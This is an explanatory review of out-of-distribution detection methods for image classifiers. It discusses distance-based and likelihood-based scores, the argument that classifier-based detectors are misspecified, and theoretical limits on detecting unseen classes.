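In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) object to AUROC because it rewards a system for accepting a picture of a cat, a known class, even if the system then labels it "dog". *SmoothOperator* (2026) points out the same flaw. Instead of using AUROC, Bisgin and colleagues fix the share of unseen inputs that the system wrongly accepts, then count the known inputs that it accepts and labels correctly.

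When the known classes were dogs and the unseen ones were things like vehicles and food, the maximum logit did better on both measures. At a false acceptance rate of 10%, it correctly handled 66% of known inputs, compared with 55% for softmax. When the known and unseen classes were similar, the maximum logit still had the higher AUROC, 0.836 against 0.801, but it correctly handled only 52% of known inputs, compared with 54% for softmax. In that test, though, softmax gave so many unseen pictures a probability of practically 1 that no threshold could bring false acceptances down to 1%. Bisgin and colleagues concluded that for similar classes none of the techniques they tested, including OpenMax, was a reasonable improvement on a simple softmax threshold.

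## Distance and low probability

The scores described so far use the logits, which are trained to tell known classes apart. A detector can instead measure how far an input is from the training examples, or how improbable it is under a model of the data, though neither directly shows whether the input belongs to an unseen class.

### Distance from the training examples

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) proposed a distance score that works with any trained classifier.

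1. Average the features of the training pictures in each class to get a class mean μ.
2. Compute one covariance matrix Σ for all classes. It records how much each feature varies around its class mean and how strongly the features vary together.
3. For a new picture with features z, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class mean, (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).
4. Use the smallest of these distances as the novelty score.

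Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 within a class and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. If a picture differs from a class mean by a on the first feature and b on the second, the formula in step 3 becomes (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19. Let the cat mean be (0, 0) and the dog mean (6, 0).

| Picture | Features | Ordinary distance to dogs | Squared Mahalanobis distance to dogs | Squared Mahalanobis distance to cats |
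|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 2) | 2.8 | 4.2 | 206 |
| B | (7, −1) | 1.4 | 20 | 329 |

If the features follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), 95% of dogs lie within a squared Mahalanobis distance of 6 from their mean. A detector with that threshold accepts A and flags B, although B is only half as far from the mean in ordinary distance. Both of A's features are above the dog average, which is common among dogs. B has one feature above average and the other below, which is rare.

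The covariance also removes the dependence on units seen in the example of weight and ear length. Switching from kilograms to grams multiplies the differences in weight and their spread by the same factor, so the distance stays the same.

Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. FPR95 was 68% for softmax and 45% for the basic Mahalanobis score. It fell to 4% when they also altered each picture slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class and combined distances from several layers of the network. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that a version without class labels detects unfamiliar inputs just as well, which suggests that the score measures something other than uncertainty about which label is correct.

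The nearest-neighbour score uses distances to individual training pictures instead of means and covariances. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) divide each picture's list of features by its Euclidean length, so that only its direction matters, and store the results for all training pictures. The novelty score of a new picture is the k-th smallest distance from its features to the stored ones. If the smallest distances are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7, the score is 0.1 for k = 1 and 0.7 for k = 3. A larger k prevents a single stray training picture from giving new pictures near it a low novelty score. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10.

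In tests by Sun and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 29%, compared with 38% for the Mahalanobis distance on the same network. The Mahalanobis results ranged from 6% on one collection of unfamiliar images to 83.5% on another, of places. They also found that the features within each class failed a statistical test for the Gaussian distribution that the Mahalanobis score assumes.

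On a network trained on ImageNet, Sun and colleagues again found that nearest neighbours did better, with an FPR95 about 25 points lower than that of a method based on the Mahalanobis distance. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested detectors on 44 ImageNet networks and found the reverse, with an average FPR95 of 42.5% for the Mahalanobis distance and 49% for nearest neighbours. They also found that, on some networks, images with small features got small Mahalanobis distances whether or not they belonged to a known class. Images in a single colour tend to produce small features, so the detector wrongly accepted them. The maximum logit tends to reject images with small features, because small features usually produce small logits.

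Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide each list of features by its length, as Sun and colleagues do, before computing the means and covariance. This lowered the average FPR95 to 35%. On three networks, the uncorrected score had failed 5, 10 and 14 of 17 tests with simple synthetic images, and the corrected score passed them all. Even on the most favourable of the 44 networks, the corrected detector still accepted 18% of the unseen pictures. The correction also made results slightly worse on three networks, two of which came from a training scheme that already gave features of fairly even length.

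### How a generative model assigns p(x)

A generative model learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data. Many can also compute or approximate p(x), the probability density at a picture x. A density is probability per unit of volume, so it can be greater than 1 and must be integrated over a region to give a probability.

One family of generative models, called flows, uses an invertible network f to turn a picture x into a list of numbers z of the same length. The designer chooses a simple density for z, usually a Gaussian. The density of the picture is then

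p(x) = p(z) × (the factor by which f stretches volume around x)

In one dimension, z = f(x) = 2x doubles the length of every interval. The same probability occupies half as much space in x as in z, so the density at x is twice the density at z. Training adjusts f to maximize the average log p(x) of the training pictures.

This suggests a simple detector, which Bishop proposed in 1994: refuse to classify any input whose p(x) is low.

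### The house numbers

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures of animals and vehicles, then computed p(x) for new CIFAR-10 pictures and for pictures of house numbers. They report the results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the picture, so lower figures mean higher density.

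| Training data | New pictures of the same kind | Unfamiliar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | House numbers: 2.389 |
| Items of clothing | 2.958 | Handwritten digits: 1.833 |

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. A gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits, so the model gives a typical house number a density about 2^3,300 times that of a typical picture from its own test set. A detector that flags low density would flag the animals and vehicles before the house numbers.

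Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem. Neither averaging five separately trained copies of Glow nor stopping the training early helped. Nalisnick and colleagues also suspected the stretching factor in the formula, because it gave house numbers their advantage. They built a version of Glow in which this factor is the same for every picture, but it still scored house numbers higher than CIFAR-10. A model trained on house numbers did not score CIFAR-10 higher than house numbers.

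Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that the house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less around them. A one-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 shows why lower variance can raise likelihood. Its log density at x is −x²/2 − 0.92. Data with a variance of 1, which the model fits perfectly, get an average log density of −1.42. Data with the same mean and a variance of 0.25 get −1.04, because they lie closer to the peak. For the constant-stretch version of Glow, an approximate calculation predicts that house numbers will get higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 whatever weights the model learns. The researchers also tested the explanation by making pictures greyer, which reduces their variance, and found that their likelihood rose.

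### The most probable point is almost never sampled

A model can assign high density to a picture and still rarely generate similar ones. In a 3,072-dimensional Gaussian where each coordinate independently has mean 0 and variance 1, the density is highest at the centre, where all the coordinates are 0. But the squared distance of a sample from the centre is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so the distance is usually close to √3,072, or 55.4. About 99.9% of samples lie between 53 and 58 from the centre, and practically none within 50.

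The density at the centre is e^1,536 times higher than at a distance of 55.4, but there is very little volume near the centre. The volume of a thin shell grows with the 3,071st power of its radius. Up to a radius of about 55, volume grows faster than density falls. Samples therefore concentrate in a shell, called the typical set, which excludes the point of highest density.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suspected that the house numbers were a case of this. The CIFAR-10 model gives house numbers high density but never generates anything like them. They proposed flagging likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low:

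1. Average −log p(x) over the training pictures.
2. Average −log p(x) over the batch of inputs to be tested, which may be a single picture.
3. Flag the batch if the two averages differ by more than ε.

To set the threshold ε, they draw many batches from known pictures held back from training and choose a value that only about 1% of these batches exceed. For the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the training average was 3.386 bits per dimension. New CIFAR-10 pictures differ from this average by 0.08 on average and pictures of house numbers by 1.00, so a test based on the size of the difference can separate them.

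Nalisnick and colleagues report success in several of the cases where plain likelihood had failed, but results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models. The test reduces a batch to one number, its average likelihood, so it cannot detect unseen inputs whose average happens to match that of the training data. Greying a picture raises its likelihood, so adding contrast to the house numbers might lower their average enough to bring it into the accepted range.

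### Changing the coordinates changes the ranking

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect model would not guarantee low density for house numbers, because density depends on how the data are written down. If the brightness x of a pixel lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, someone could record x² or x³ instead without losing any information. The density in the new coordinate is the old density divided by the rate at which the new coordinate changes with x. That rate is 2x for x² and 3x² for x³, so the new densities are 1 and 2/(3x).

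| Recorded quantity | Density of the pixel with x = 0.2 | Density of the pixel with x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x³ | 3.3 | 0.83 |

The model of the data is exactly right in every row. The darker pixel is less probable in the first row and more probable in the last. In the middle row all pixels are equally probable, so neither low density nor the typicality test can distinguish between them.

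Le Lan and Dinh prove that if a density is positive everywhere on a convex space, an invertible change of coordinates can put the points in almost any desired order of density. In two or more dimensions, such a change can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. They argue that whether a picture is anomalous should not depend on its file format, so density alone cannot define an anomaly.

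Le Lan and Dinh concede that few people choose coordinates to mislead a detector. But cameras and image processing also alter the coordinates, and nobody tunes them for anomaly detection. Digital pictures are discrete, so they have true probabilities, which relabelling doesn't change. Le Lan and Dinh answer that these probabilities depend on an equally arbitrary choice of which pictures to count as the same.

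The argument does not rule out that density could work well in a well-chosen representation. The Mahalanobis score is a log density, up to constants, under a Gaussian model of each class. Changing the units of the features does not affect how it ranks inputs, but a nonlinear change, such as replacing x with x³, can. Its better results must therefore be due in large part to the features in which it measures distance.

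### Comparing two densities

The ratio of two densities does not depend on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. The ratio also has a direct meaning. If p is the density of known inputs, q the density of unseen ones and u the share of inputs that are unseen, then

odds that x is unseen = u / (1 − u) × q(x) / p(x)

Suppose 1% of inputs come from unseen classes, and let p and q be an input's probability density under the seen and unseen classes. A picture of an otterhound, a rare breed of dog, might have p = 0.001 and q = 0.01. A picture of an aeroplane against a clear sky might have p = 0.01 and q = 10. A detector that flags low p would flag the otterhound first. But combining the ratio q/p with the 1% base rate gives the otterhound a 9% chance of belonging to an unseen class and the aeroplane a 91% chance.

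Estimating q is difficult because it describes inputs nobody has collected. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) replaces q with a background model trained on randomly altered copies of the known data. The alterations are meant to destroy what is distinctive about the known classes while preserving general statistics, which then cancel in the ratio. In a test on DNA sequences, plain likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C. The ratio depended on it much less and performed better, with an AUROC of 0.755, but still made many errors. Detection was better for classes genetically further from the known ones.

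The Mahalanobis distance has a similar variant, which subtracts the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together. In Müller and Hein's comparison, it barely improved on the original, with an average FPR95 of 41.8% against 42.5%. When both were corrected for feature length, the variant did worse, at 38.9% against 34.9%.

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make the assumption about unseen inputs explicit. They assume a distribution for these inputs and derive from it how a detector should transform a network's features, and different assumptions lead to different transformations. They report that their transformation was the only one of 21 methods to rank in the top three on every dataset and network they tested.

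### Rare dogs and common rabbits

Even with an excellent density model, a rare input can belong to a known class and a common one to an unknown class. In the shelter example, a detector that models the whole archive will tend to accept the unlabelled rabbits and flag a rare breed such as the otterhound, the reverse of what open-set recognition requires. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for self-driving cars between a kangaroo, which belongs to an unseen class, and a vehicle with a large bullbar, which is an unusual member of a known class.

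Fitting the model only to the labelled pictures removes the rabbits from the reference data, but the otterhound is still rare. Whether the nearest-neighbour score marks it as novel may depend on k. If the training set has 20 otterhounds and k is 50, at least 30 of the 50 nearest pictures must show something else, so the score is low only if the network gives otterhounds features like those of other dogs. With k = 5, the otterhounds in the training set are enough to give a new otterhound a low score, but five rabbits mislabelled as cats are also enough to give a new rabbit one.

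No choice of k helps if the features of rabbits and cats overlap. Li, Lu and colleagues measured this limit in their 2025 criticism of the standard detectors.

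## The argument that detectors do not measure novelty

Pictures of rabbits and cats can have overlapping features because a network trained on cats and dogs has no need to tell a rabbit from a cat. Li and colleagues turn this into a general argument against detectors built on ordinary classifiers:

1. Training on known classes produces features that separate those classes, and nothing in it calls for any others.
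2. Detectors use these features, or the uncertainty about the label that results from them.
3. Having unusual features or an uncertain label is not the same as coming from a different distribution.
4. Some of the detectors' errors will therefore remain however good the score is.

They conclude that using such classifiers to detect unseen inputs is "a wholly misspecified enterprise". A model is misspecified when its design leaves out something it needs to give the right answer, such as a "neither" option in a cat–dog classifier. Most proposals for improving detectors address one of these four steps.

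### Features the classifier never learned

In the simplest test, Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10. It correctly classified 95% of new pictures from these classes. They then gave it pictures of dogs, and the features it computed for them fell almost entirely among those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

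It is easy to find fault with a small three-class network, so they also examined four networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each network they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that uses the network's last-layer features to separate known from unseen pictures. The oracle learned from examples of both kinds, which no real detector has. The unseen pictures came from ImageNet-OOD (other ImageNet categories), Textures (surfaces and patterns) and iNaturalist (photographs of species). On the harder collections, even the oracle could not fully separate known from unseen pictures.

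Li and colleagues call 1 minus the oracle's AUROC the irreducible error. If the oracle scores 0.95, it puts 5% of known–unseen pairs in the wrong order. The error is irreducible only for a linear classifier that reads the last layer. A curved boundary, or features from earlier layers, might separate some of the pictures that this classifier cannot.

Much of the other error arises because the Mahalanobis distance mixes the useful features a network has learned with irrelevant ones. The researchers reduced the features to the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions in which the known and unseen pictures together varied most, and kept whichever number gave the best result. This raised the distance's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. On one network, the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so a designer cannot choose the best directions without knowing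 what kinds of unseen pictures will appear.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in 19 tests on seven datasets. A linear classifier trained with labelled examples of the unseen inputs had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. The title overstates some of the results. When the unseen class was office memos, the AUROC was 0.985 with labelled examples and 0.937 for the Mahalanobis distance without them. The gap was wider for a newsgroup about Mac hardware, where the classifier reached 0.88 and the detectors at most 0.60.

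One response to the claim that a classifier learns only what separates its known classes is to use larger pretrained networks, since pretraining on varied pictures produces many more features. Li and colleagues tested 12 networks, the largest of which, a version of DINOv2, was pretrained on 142 million images. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's error fell slowly with network size and was still over 5% for the largest network. The best of six detection scores did worse than the oracle on every network. The FPR95 of the maximum logit fell from 80% on a standard ImageNet network to 45% on the largest one, which still let through almost half of the unseen pictures.

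In a wider comparison of 54 networks, AUROC rose sharply for those whose pretraining data included the supposedly unseen categories, although their accuracy on known classes hardly changed. Pretraining therefore helps most when it has already exposed the network to the classes treated as new.

### Missing familiar features

Detectors built on classifiers still do better than chance in most tests. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that the maximum logit works mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. Many features have high values when a picture contains a certain pattern, such as fur, and the dog logit adds up the features that count in favour of "dog". An aeroplane has few of the patterns that count in favour of any known class, so all the logits stay low, and the detector can score it as novel without responding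 to its propeller.

In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, pictures from known classes had about ten features above a chosen level, compared with about six for pictures from unseen classes. To check that the missing features concerned the object and not its background, Dietterich and Guyer trained another network on eight kinds of object and held back seven. They blurred only the object in each known picture and recorded which features fell or rose. They then sorted the features by this effect and by whether each feature counted for or against the predicted class.

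Counting only the sorted features, the lowest maximum logit for an unseen picture was 7.5 below the average for known pictures. Weaker responses from features that detect part of a familiar object and count in favour of the class accounted for 6.2 of this shortfall. Features that rise when familiar content is missing and count against the class accounted for 1.1, and everything else for 0.2. Across 857 unseen pictures, the absence of features that detect familiar parts explained nearly all the variation in novelty scores. The sorting used only known pictures, so it would have left out any feature that responds only to unseen objects.

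The hypothesis led to three predictions:

- **Hiding a known object should make it look novel.** Blurring the objects in known pictures reduced the AUROC for telling them from unseen ones from 0.671 to 0.540.
- **Training on extra classes should help.** A network trained on ten CIFAR-100 classes had an AUROC of 0.757 on ten unseen ones. Adding 80 other classes to the training raised this to 0.886, even though the score still used only the logits of the original ten.
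- **The maximum logit should beat the Mahalanobis distance**, which does not select the features relevant to each class. It did so on all five tests, for example by 0.883 to 0.597 on CIFAR-10. This is weaker support, because Müller and Hein later found that results for the Mahalanobis distance depend heavily on the network.

The hypothesis also implies that a familiar object can keep a detector from noticing a new one. If a picture shows a dog next to a raccoon, the dog's features produce a high dog logit, and the detector accepts the picture. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each separately, which requires an object finder that also works on unfamiliar objects such as the raccoon.

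An attacker can deliberately add familiar features. In *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) altered only the test pictures of unseen classes and reduced the AUROC of the maximum logit from 0.83 to 0.01.

On this account, missing features are evidence of an unseen class, but that evidence disappears when the new class shares the features of a known one, as the dogs did with the cats. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap".

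### Label uncertainty in the wrong places

Li and colleagues support the third step by showing that known pictures can have very uncertain labels and unseen pictures very certain ones.

Some ImageNet pictures show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse. The network splits its probability among those classes, even though the picture comes from the training distribution. When Li and colleagues tested how well logit-based scores separate pictures with several correct labels from those in ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

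Mistakes on known classes cause the same confusion. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) examined networks trained on partly mislabelled data. Known pictures that these networks misclassified with low confidence had energy scores in the same range as unseen pictures. These low-confidence mistakes made up 93% of all misclassified known pictures. Flagging them may still be useful, since the system would have got them wrong, but such a flag is weak evidence that a new class has appeared.

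A small network that Li and colleagues trained to tell cars from trucks made the opposite error. It labelled dogs "truck" with about the same confidence as it labelled trucks. Large networks made similar errors with striped patterns from the Textures dataset. No logit-based score could tell these patterns from ImageNet pictures much better than chance. Across 14 networks and three collections of unseen images, the average FPR95 was 66.5% for softmax and over 60% for the maximum logit, the energy and the entropy of the prediction.

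Li and colleagues also tested a language model, BART, on sentence pairs. It had to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 96% of the time on familiar kinds of text. On pairs drawn from image captions, FPR95 was 95% to 96%, which is what a random score would give. On pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles, FPR95 was 83% to 88%.

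The caption result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three possible answers apply to captions as well as to other sentences, so the model should usually still answer. The scores failed to detect a change of source, which counts against them as OOD detectors, but the captions introduced no new class for them to detect.

Combining uncertainty with distance helps only if the two fail on different pictures. Li and colleagues put the softmax and Mahalanobis scores on the same scale and added them. The sum did better on Textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. The logits are calculated from the features, so both scores fail when known and unseen pictures have the same features.

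### Whether disagreement is the right kind of uncertainty

Defenders of ensembles and Bayesian networks accept that uncertainty about which label fits is a poor sign of novelty, but argue that disagreement between models is a good one. Li and colleagues respond that disagreement comes from a shortage of training data. With unlimited pictures of cats and dogs, a Bayesian network would converge on one set of weights, and there would be no disagreement left to show that a picture of an aeroplane was new.

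They tested this with a Bayesian final layer on top of fixed features, trained to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training pictures, the range of plausible weights shrank and detection worsened until it was close to that of a single ordinary network.

The argument assumes that more data of the known kind always leads to a single model. But two networks could agree on every possible image of a cat or dog and still respond differently to aeroplanes, so no number of those images would narrow the choice to one model. The experiment cannot rule this out, because it varied only the last layer. Dietterich and Guyer expect ensembles to bring only modest gains unless their members learn different features.

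*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason to separate disagreement from novelty. Common measures of disagreement estimate regret, which is how much worse a model's prediction is than the best possible prediction for that input. Regret depends on the labels, whereas the best possible score for OOD detection, the density ratio described earlier, does not.

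They compared 14 methods on CIFAR-10 test pictures, each labelled by about 50 people, which allowed them to estimate regret directly. If the methods that estimated regret well were also good detectors, the two tasks would rank the methods similarly. The correlation between the rankings was only 0.18 when the unseen pictures resembled the known ones and 0.04 when they did not. It was higher on a dataset of faces labelled by age, at 0.64 and 0.47, so methods that are good at one task are sometimes good at the other.

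Disagreement can still improve on overall uncertainty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) compared two detectors on laser scans of streets. The first used the total uncertainty of an ensemble. In one scene it missed a placard, a type of object not seen in training, and flagged the border between a pavement and some plants, where the right label was unclear. The second isolated epistemic uncertainty and did better, with an AUROC of 0.911, but its FPR95 was still 40%.

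### Training on examples of the unknown

Another reply targets the second step. Detectors need not rely on quantities left over from ordinary classification, because designers can train the network to respond to outliers. Outlier exposure adds a collection of sample outliers to the training data and uses the objective

average loss on known pictures + α × average loss on outliers

where the target for each outlier is an equal probability for every class. The number α sets how much the outliers count. For a cat–dog classifier the target is 50% each. An aeroplane labelled "dog" with 95% confidence has a loss of −½ log 0.95 − ½ log 0.05, or 1.52, while one given 50% for each class has the minimum loss of 0.69. Training therefore moves the network towards equal probabilities for pictures like the outliers.

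Li and colleagues applied this to a CIFAR-10 network with α = 0.5, using outliers from other ImageNet categories. Detection improved for most of the unseen classes they tested but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. The network also became worse at classifying, and its accuracy fell by more than 10 points on known classes in a changed form, such as blurred pictures or similar pictures from other datasets. Training a network to have low confidence on a wide range of unfamiliar pictures can easily lower its confidence on unusual pictures of known classes, such as a dog in a raincoat.

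A designer could avoid the loss of accuracy by using the retrained network only as a detector and an ordinary one to classify. But the detector might then reject the dog in the raincoat, and it would still depend on the choice of outliers.

Adding a class for "anything else" is a more direct repair, because it gives the network an output for the missing answer. Li and colleagues call it the most natural one. In the test described earlier, the extra class worked mainly for objects like the cups and skyscrapers it was trained on, so they conclude that its training examples must share some structure and represent what the system will encounter. This may be realistic for a shelter that expects rabbits and raccoons, but they doubt it is for a self-driving car, which encounters something different each time.

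### Models of the data alone

Generative models avoid the first two steps because they estimate p(x) without labels. Li and colleagues object that p(x) is only one of the two densities in the density ratio. In their example, the known data are normally distributed with mean 0 and the unseen data with mean 2, both with variance 1. The detector fits a normal distribution with the same variance and flags points where its density is low.

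The perfect model of the known data is centred on 0, but moving the centre to the left improves detection. Known points to the left of 0 then look more normal, and the unseen points look more unusual. The table gives the AUROC for two positions of the centre, and includes a case where the unseen data lie around −2 instead.

| Centre of the detector's model | Unseen data around 2 | Unseen data around −2 |
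|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| −3 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The figure of 0.92 is the best any score can achieve when the unseen data lie around 2. It comes from a model that is badly wrong about the known data, so a better density model can be a worse detector. But the improvement depends on knowing where the unseen data are. If they are on the other side, the same change makes detection much worse, so the correct model is safer when their location is unknown.

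Li and colleagues found the same tension in real features. They gradually replaced the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis score with one that treats all features alike. As they did, the underlying Gaussian model fitted the known pictures less and less well but steadily got better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. They also trained flows of different sizes on photographs of faces, and the flows that fitted new faces best were not the best at detecting CIFAR-10 pictures.

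The Diffusion Transformer, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures, detected unfamiliar images reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. It often reconstructed noisy textures accurately without having trained on them, so its reconstruction error did not mark them as unfamiliar.

How unusual an input looks also depends on the level of detail a model captures. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, spread evenly over 10 breeds of cat and 1,000 breeds of dog. Each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that captures breeds makes every dog look 100 times more unusual than every cat. A model that captures only species makes cats and dogs look equally unusual. The data do not determine which differences count, so someone has to decide.

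### Is "fundamentally misspecified" too strong?

Good benchmark results challenge the conclusion that substantial errors will remain. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.995 and an FPR95 of 1.4% on laser scans, so a detector can work very well on a particular kind of unseen object. But AUROC can make a detector look better than it is when unseen objects are rare. In the same comparison, a simpler training method had an AUROC of 0.945 but an average precision of 2%, meaning that, averaged over thresholds, only about one flag in 50 was correct. The best method had an average precision of 74%.

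In lecture slides, Dietterich (2021) objects that tests using a second dataset rarely match real use. For example, a network that reads postcodes is unlikely to receive pictures of clothing. New categories within the same kind of data are more relevant and usually harder to detect.

Benchmarks can also make detectors look worse than they are. Balachandran traced an AUROC of 0.326 to a test that counted memos as unseen although both the network and the detector had trained on them. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data, the same detector scored 0.911.

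"Misspecified" is a fair description of the scores, because they measure distance or label uncertainty rather than the density ratio. They can still be useful. Inputs from unseen classes often lack familiar features, and richer training strengthens that link, as the experiment with 80 extra classes showed. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a classifier trained only on known classes cannot guarantee detection and often fails when new classes resemble old ones.

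*Position* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the argument, limits the claim in its title to supervised classifiers, where the experiments are most extensive. The longer version extends the claim to nearly all existing methods. It also argues that detection is not inherently difficult, since a dog is plainly different from a car or a truck. It calls for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution.

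That probability depends on the density of the unseen inputs, which can't be learned from pictures of cars and trucks. A designer must get it from sample outliers, from pretraining on other data or from an assumption about what is likely to appear. Any of these can be a poor guide to the next unseen class, as the cups and skyscrapers were to hamsters. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the task itself and would remain even for a detector designed to estimate exactly that probability.

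## What can be proved about unseen cases

Recognising that a particular input is new and estimating how often new inputs will come are separate problems. A shelter might estimate that one arrival in twelve belongs to a kind it has never admitted, even if its detector cannot pick out those arrivals from their pictures. Most of the proofs about recognising a particular new input show what cannot be done. There is a simple way to estimate the rate of new inputs, but it depends on a strict assumption about how inputs arrive.

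### Any accepted region can hide an unseen class

A detector accepts inputs in one region of the input space and rejects the rest. There could be an unseen class whose members all lie inside that region, and the detector would accept every one of them, as a detector trained on dogs might accept wolves. Only a detector that rejects every input is guaranteed to reject every possible unseen class.

The problem remains even if known and unseen classes never share a picture. Suppose a coin toss assigns each of a million possible pictures to either the known class or the unseen class, and a detector trains on 1,000 pictures from the known class. Because the tosses are independent, these pictures give no information about which class the other 999,000 belong to. If half of the test inputs come from the unseen class, any detector will be wrong about half the time, on average, on pictures outside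 its training set.

Real pictures that look alike usually show the same kind of thing. Any proof that detection works has to assume some regularity of this sort, and the results below differ mainly in how much they assume.

### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, approach the problem through PAC learning. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the theory describes when a learner can generalise from examples. A share u of the test inputs comes from unseen classes. The designer chooses a family of classifiers, each of which can answer with a known class or with "unseen". The training set S contains n examples, all from known classes. Let R(h) be the average loss of classifier h on the test inputs. Detection is learnable if there is an algorithm A for which

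E[R(A(S)) − inf R(h)] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0 as n grows

Here inf R(h) is the lowest loss that any classifier in the family can approach, and E averages over training sets. The same algorithm and the same ε(n) must work for every combination of known and unseen distributions under consideration. Success is measured relative to the family, so matching its best classifier counts even if that classifier is poor. For example, with one known class, a family whose only member accepts everything is learnable, even though that classifier never detects an unseen case.

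Fang and colleagues derive a necessary condition for the usual case in which u is unknown. For every value of u,

lowest loss overall = (1 − u) × lowest loss on known inputs + u × lowest loss on unseen inputs

The two terms on the right may come from different classifiers, so the equation holds only if a single classifier can come arbitrarily close to the best result on both kinds of input.

Overlap between known and unseen classes can break this condition. Suppose dogs are the only known class and wolves the only unseen one. A fifth of the dogs and half of the wolves fall in a region where nothing distinguishes them, and the detector must accept or reject everything in that region. It makes no mistakes elsewhere.

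| Share of wolves (u) | Error if it accepts the region | Error if it rejects the region |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% |
| 50% | 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% | 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% |

A detector that accepts everything makes no errors on dogs, and one that rejects everything makes none on wolves, so the right-hand side of the condition is zero. The left-hand side is 5% or 10%. The best choice depends on how common wolves are, but the training pictures show only dogs and are the same in both cases, so adding more of them would not help.

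It follows that no algorithm can handle every possible distribution unless all classifiers in the family accept exactly the same inputs. Fang and colleagues then assume that known and unseen inputs never overlap, and find that detection can still be unlearnable. This result concerns families with a finite VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees learnability in ordinary classification, but it does not do so here if, for every input, the family contains a classifier that rejects it, and there is no limit on how many inputs a classifier in the family can accept.

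A small example shows why a limited family of classifiers causes trouble. Suppose inputs are numbers, each classifier accepts a single interval, and the known inputs are 1s and 3s in equal numbers. If a fraction u of all inputs are unseen and these are all 2s, no interval accepts every known input and rejects the unseen ones. Accepting all three numbers gives an error of u, while accepting only the 1s gives (1 − u)/2. Accepting all three is therefore better only when u is below a third. The training data again cannot settle the choice, because they contain no unseen inputs from which to estimate u.

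Fang and colleagues prove similar results for AUROC, which doesn't depend on u. The difficulty with AUROC is that the ranking that best separates dogs from wolves may differ from the one that best separates dogs from foxes, and the training data don't show whether wolves or foxes will appear.

### What the positive results assume

Fang and colleagues also prove that when known and unseen inputs never overlap, detection is learnable with a sufficiently large fully connected network if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, but a small colour picture with 3,072 values at 256 levels each can take about 10^7,398 forms. The theorem guarantees success as the training set grows without limit. In a case like the coin tosses, the detector would first have to see a large share of all possible pictures.

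Another positive result requires a limit on how concentrated the data can be. If known and unseen inputs are mixed in equal parts, the density of the mixture must stay between 1/b and b throughout the space, for some fixed b. The upper limit prevents an unseen class from being concentrated in a small gap that the training data happened to miss. Detection is then learnable if the family of classifiers is not too complex and contains a perfect classifier for every case. A perfect classifier can exist only if known and unseen inputs don't overlap, so this result doesn't cover the wolf example, where they do.

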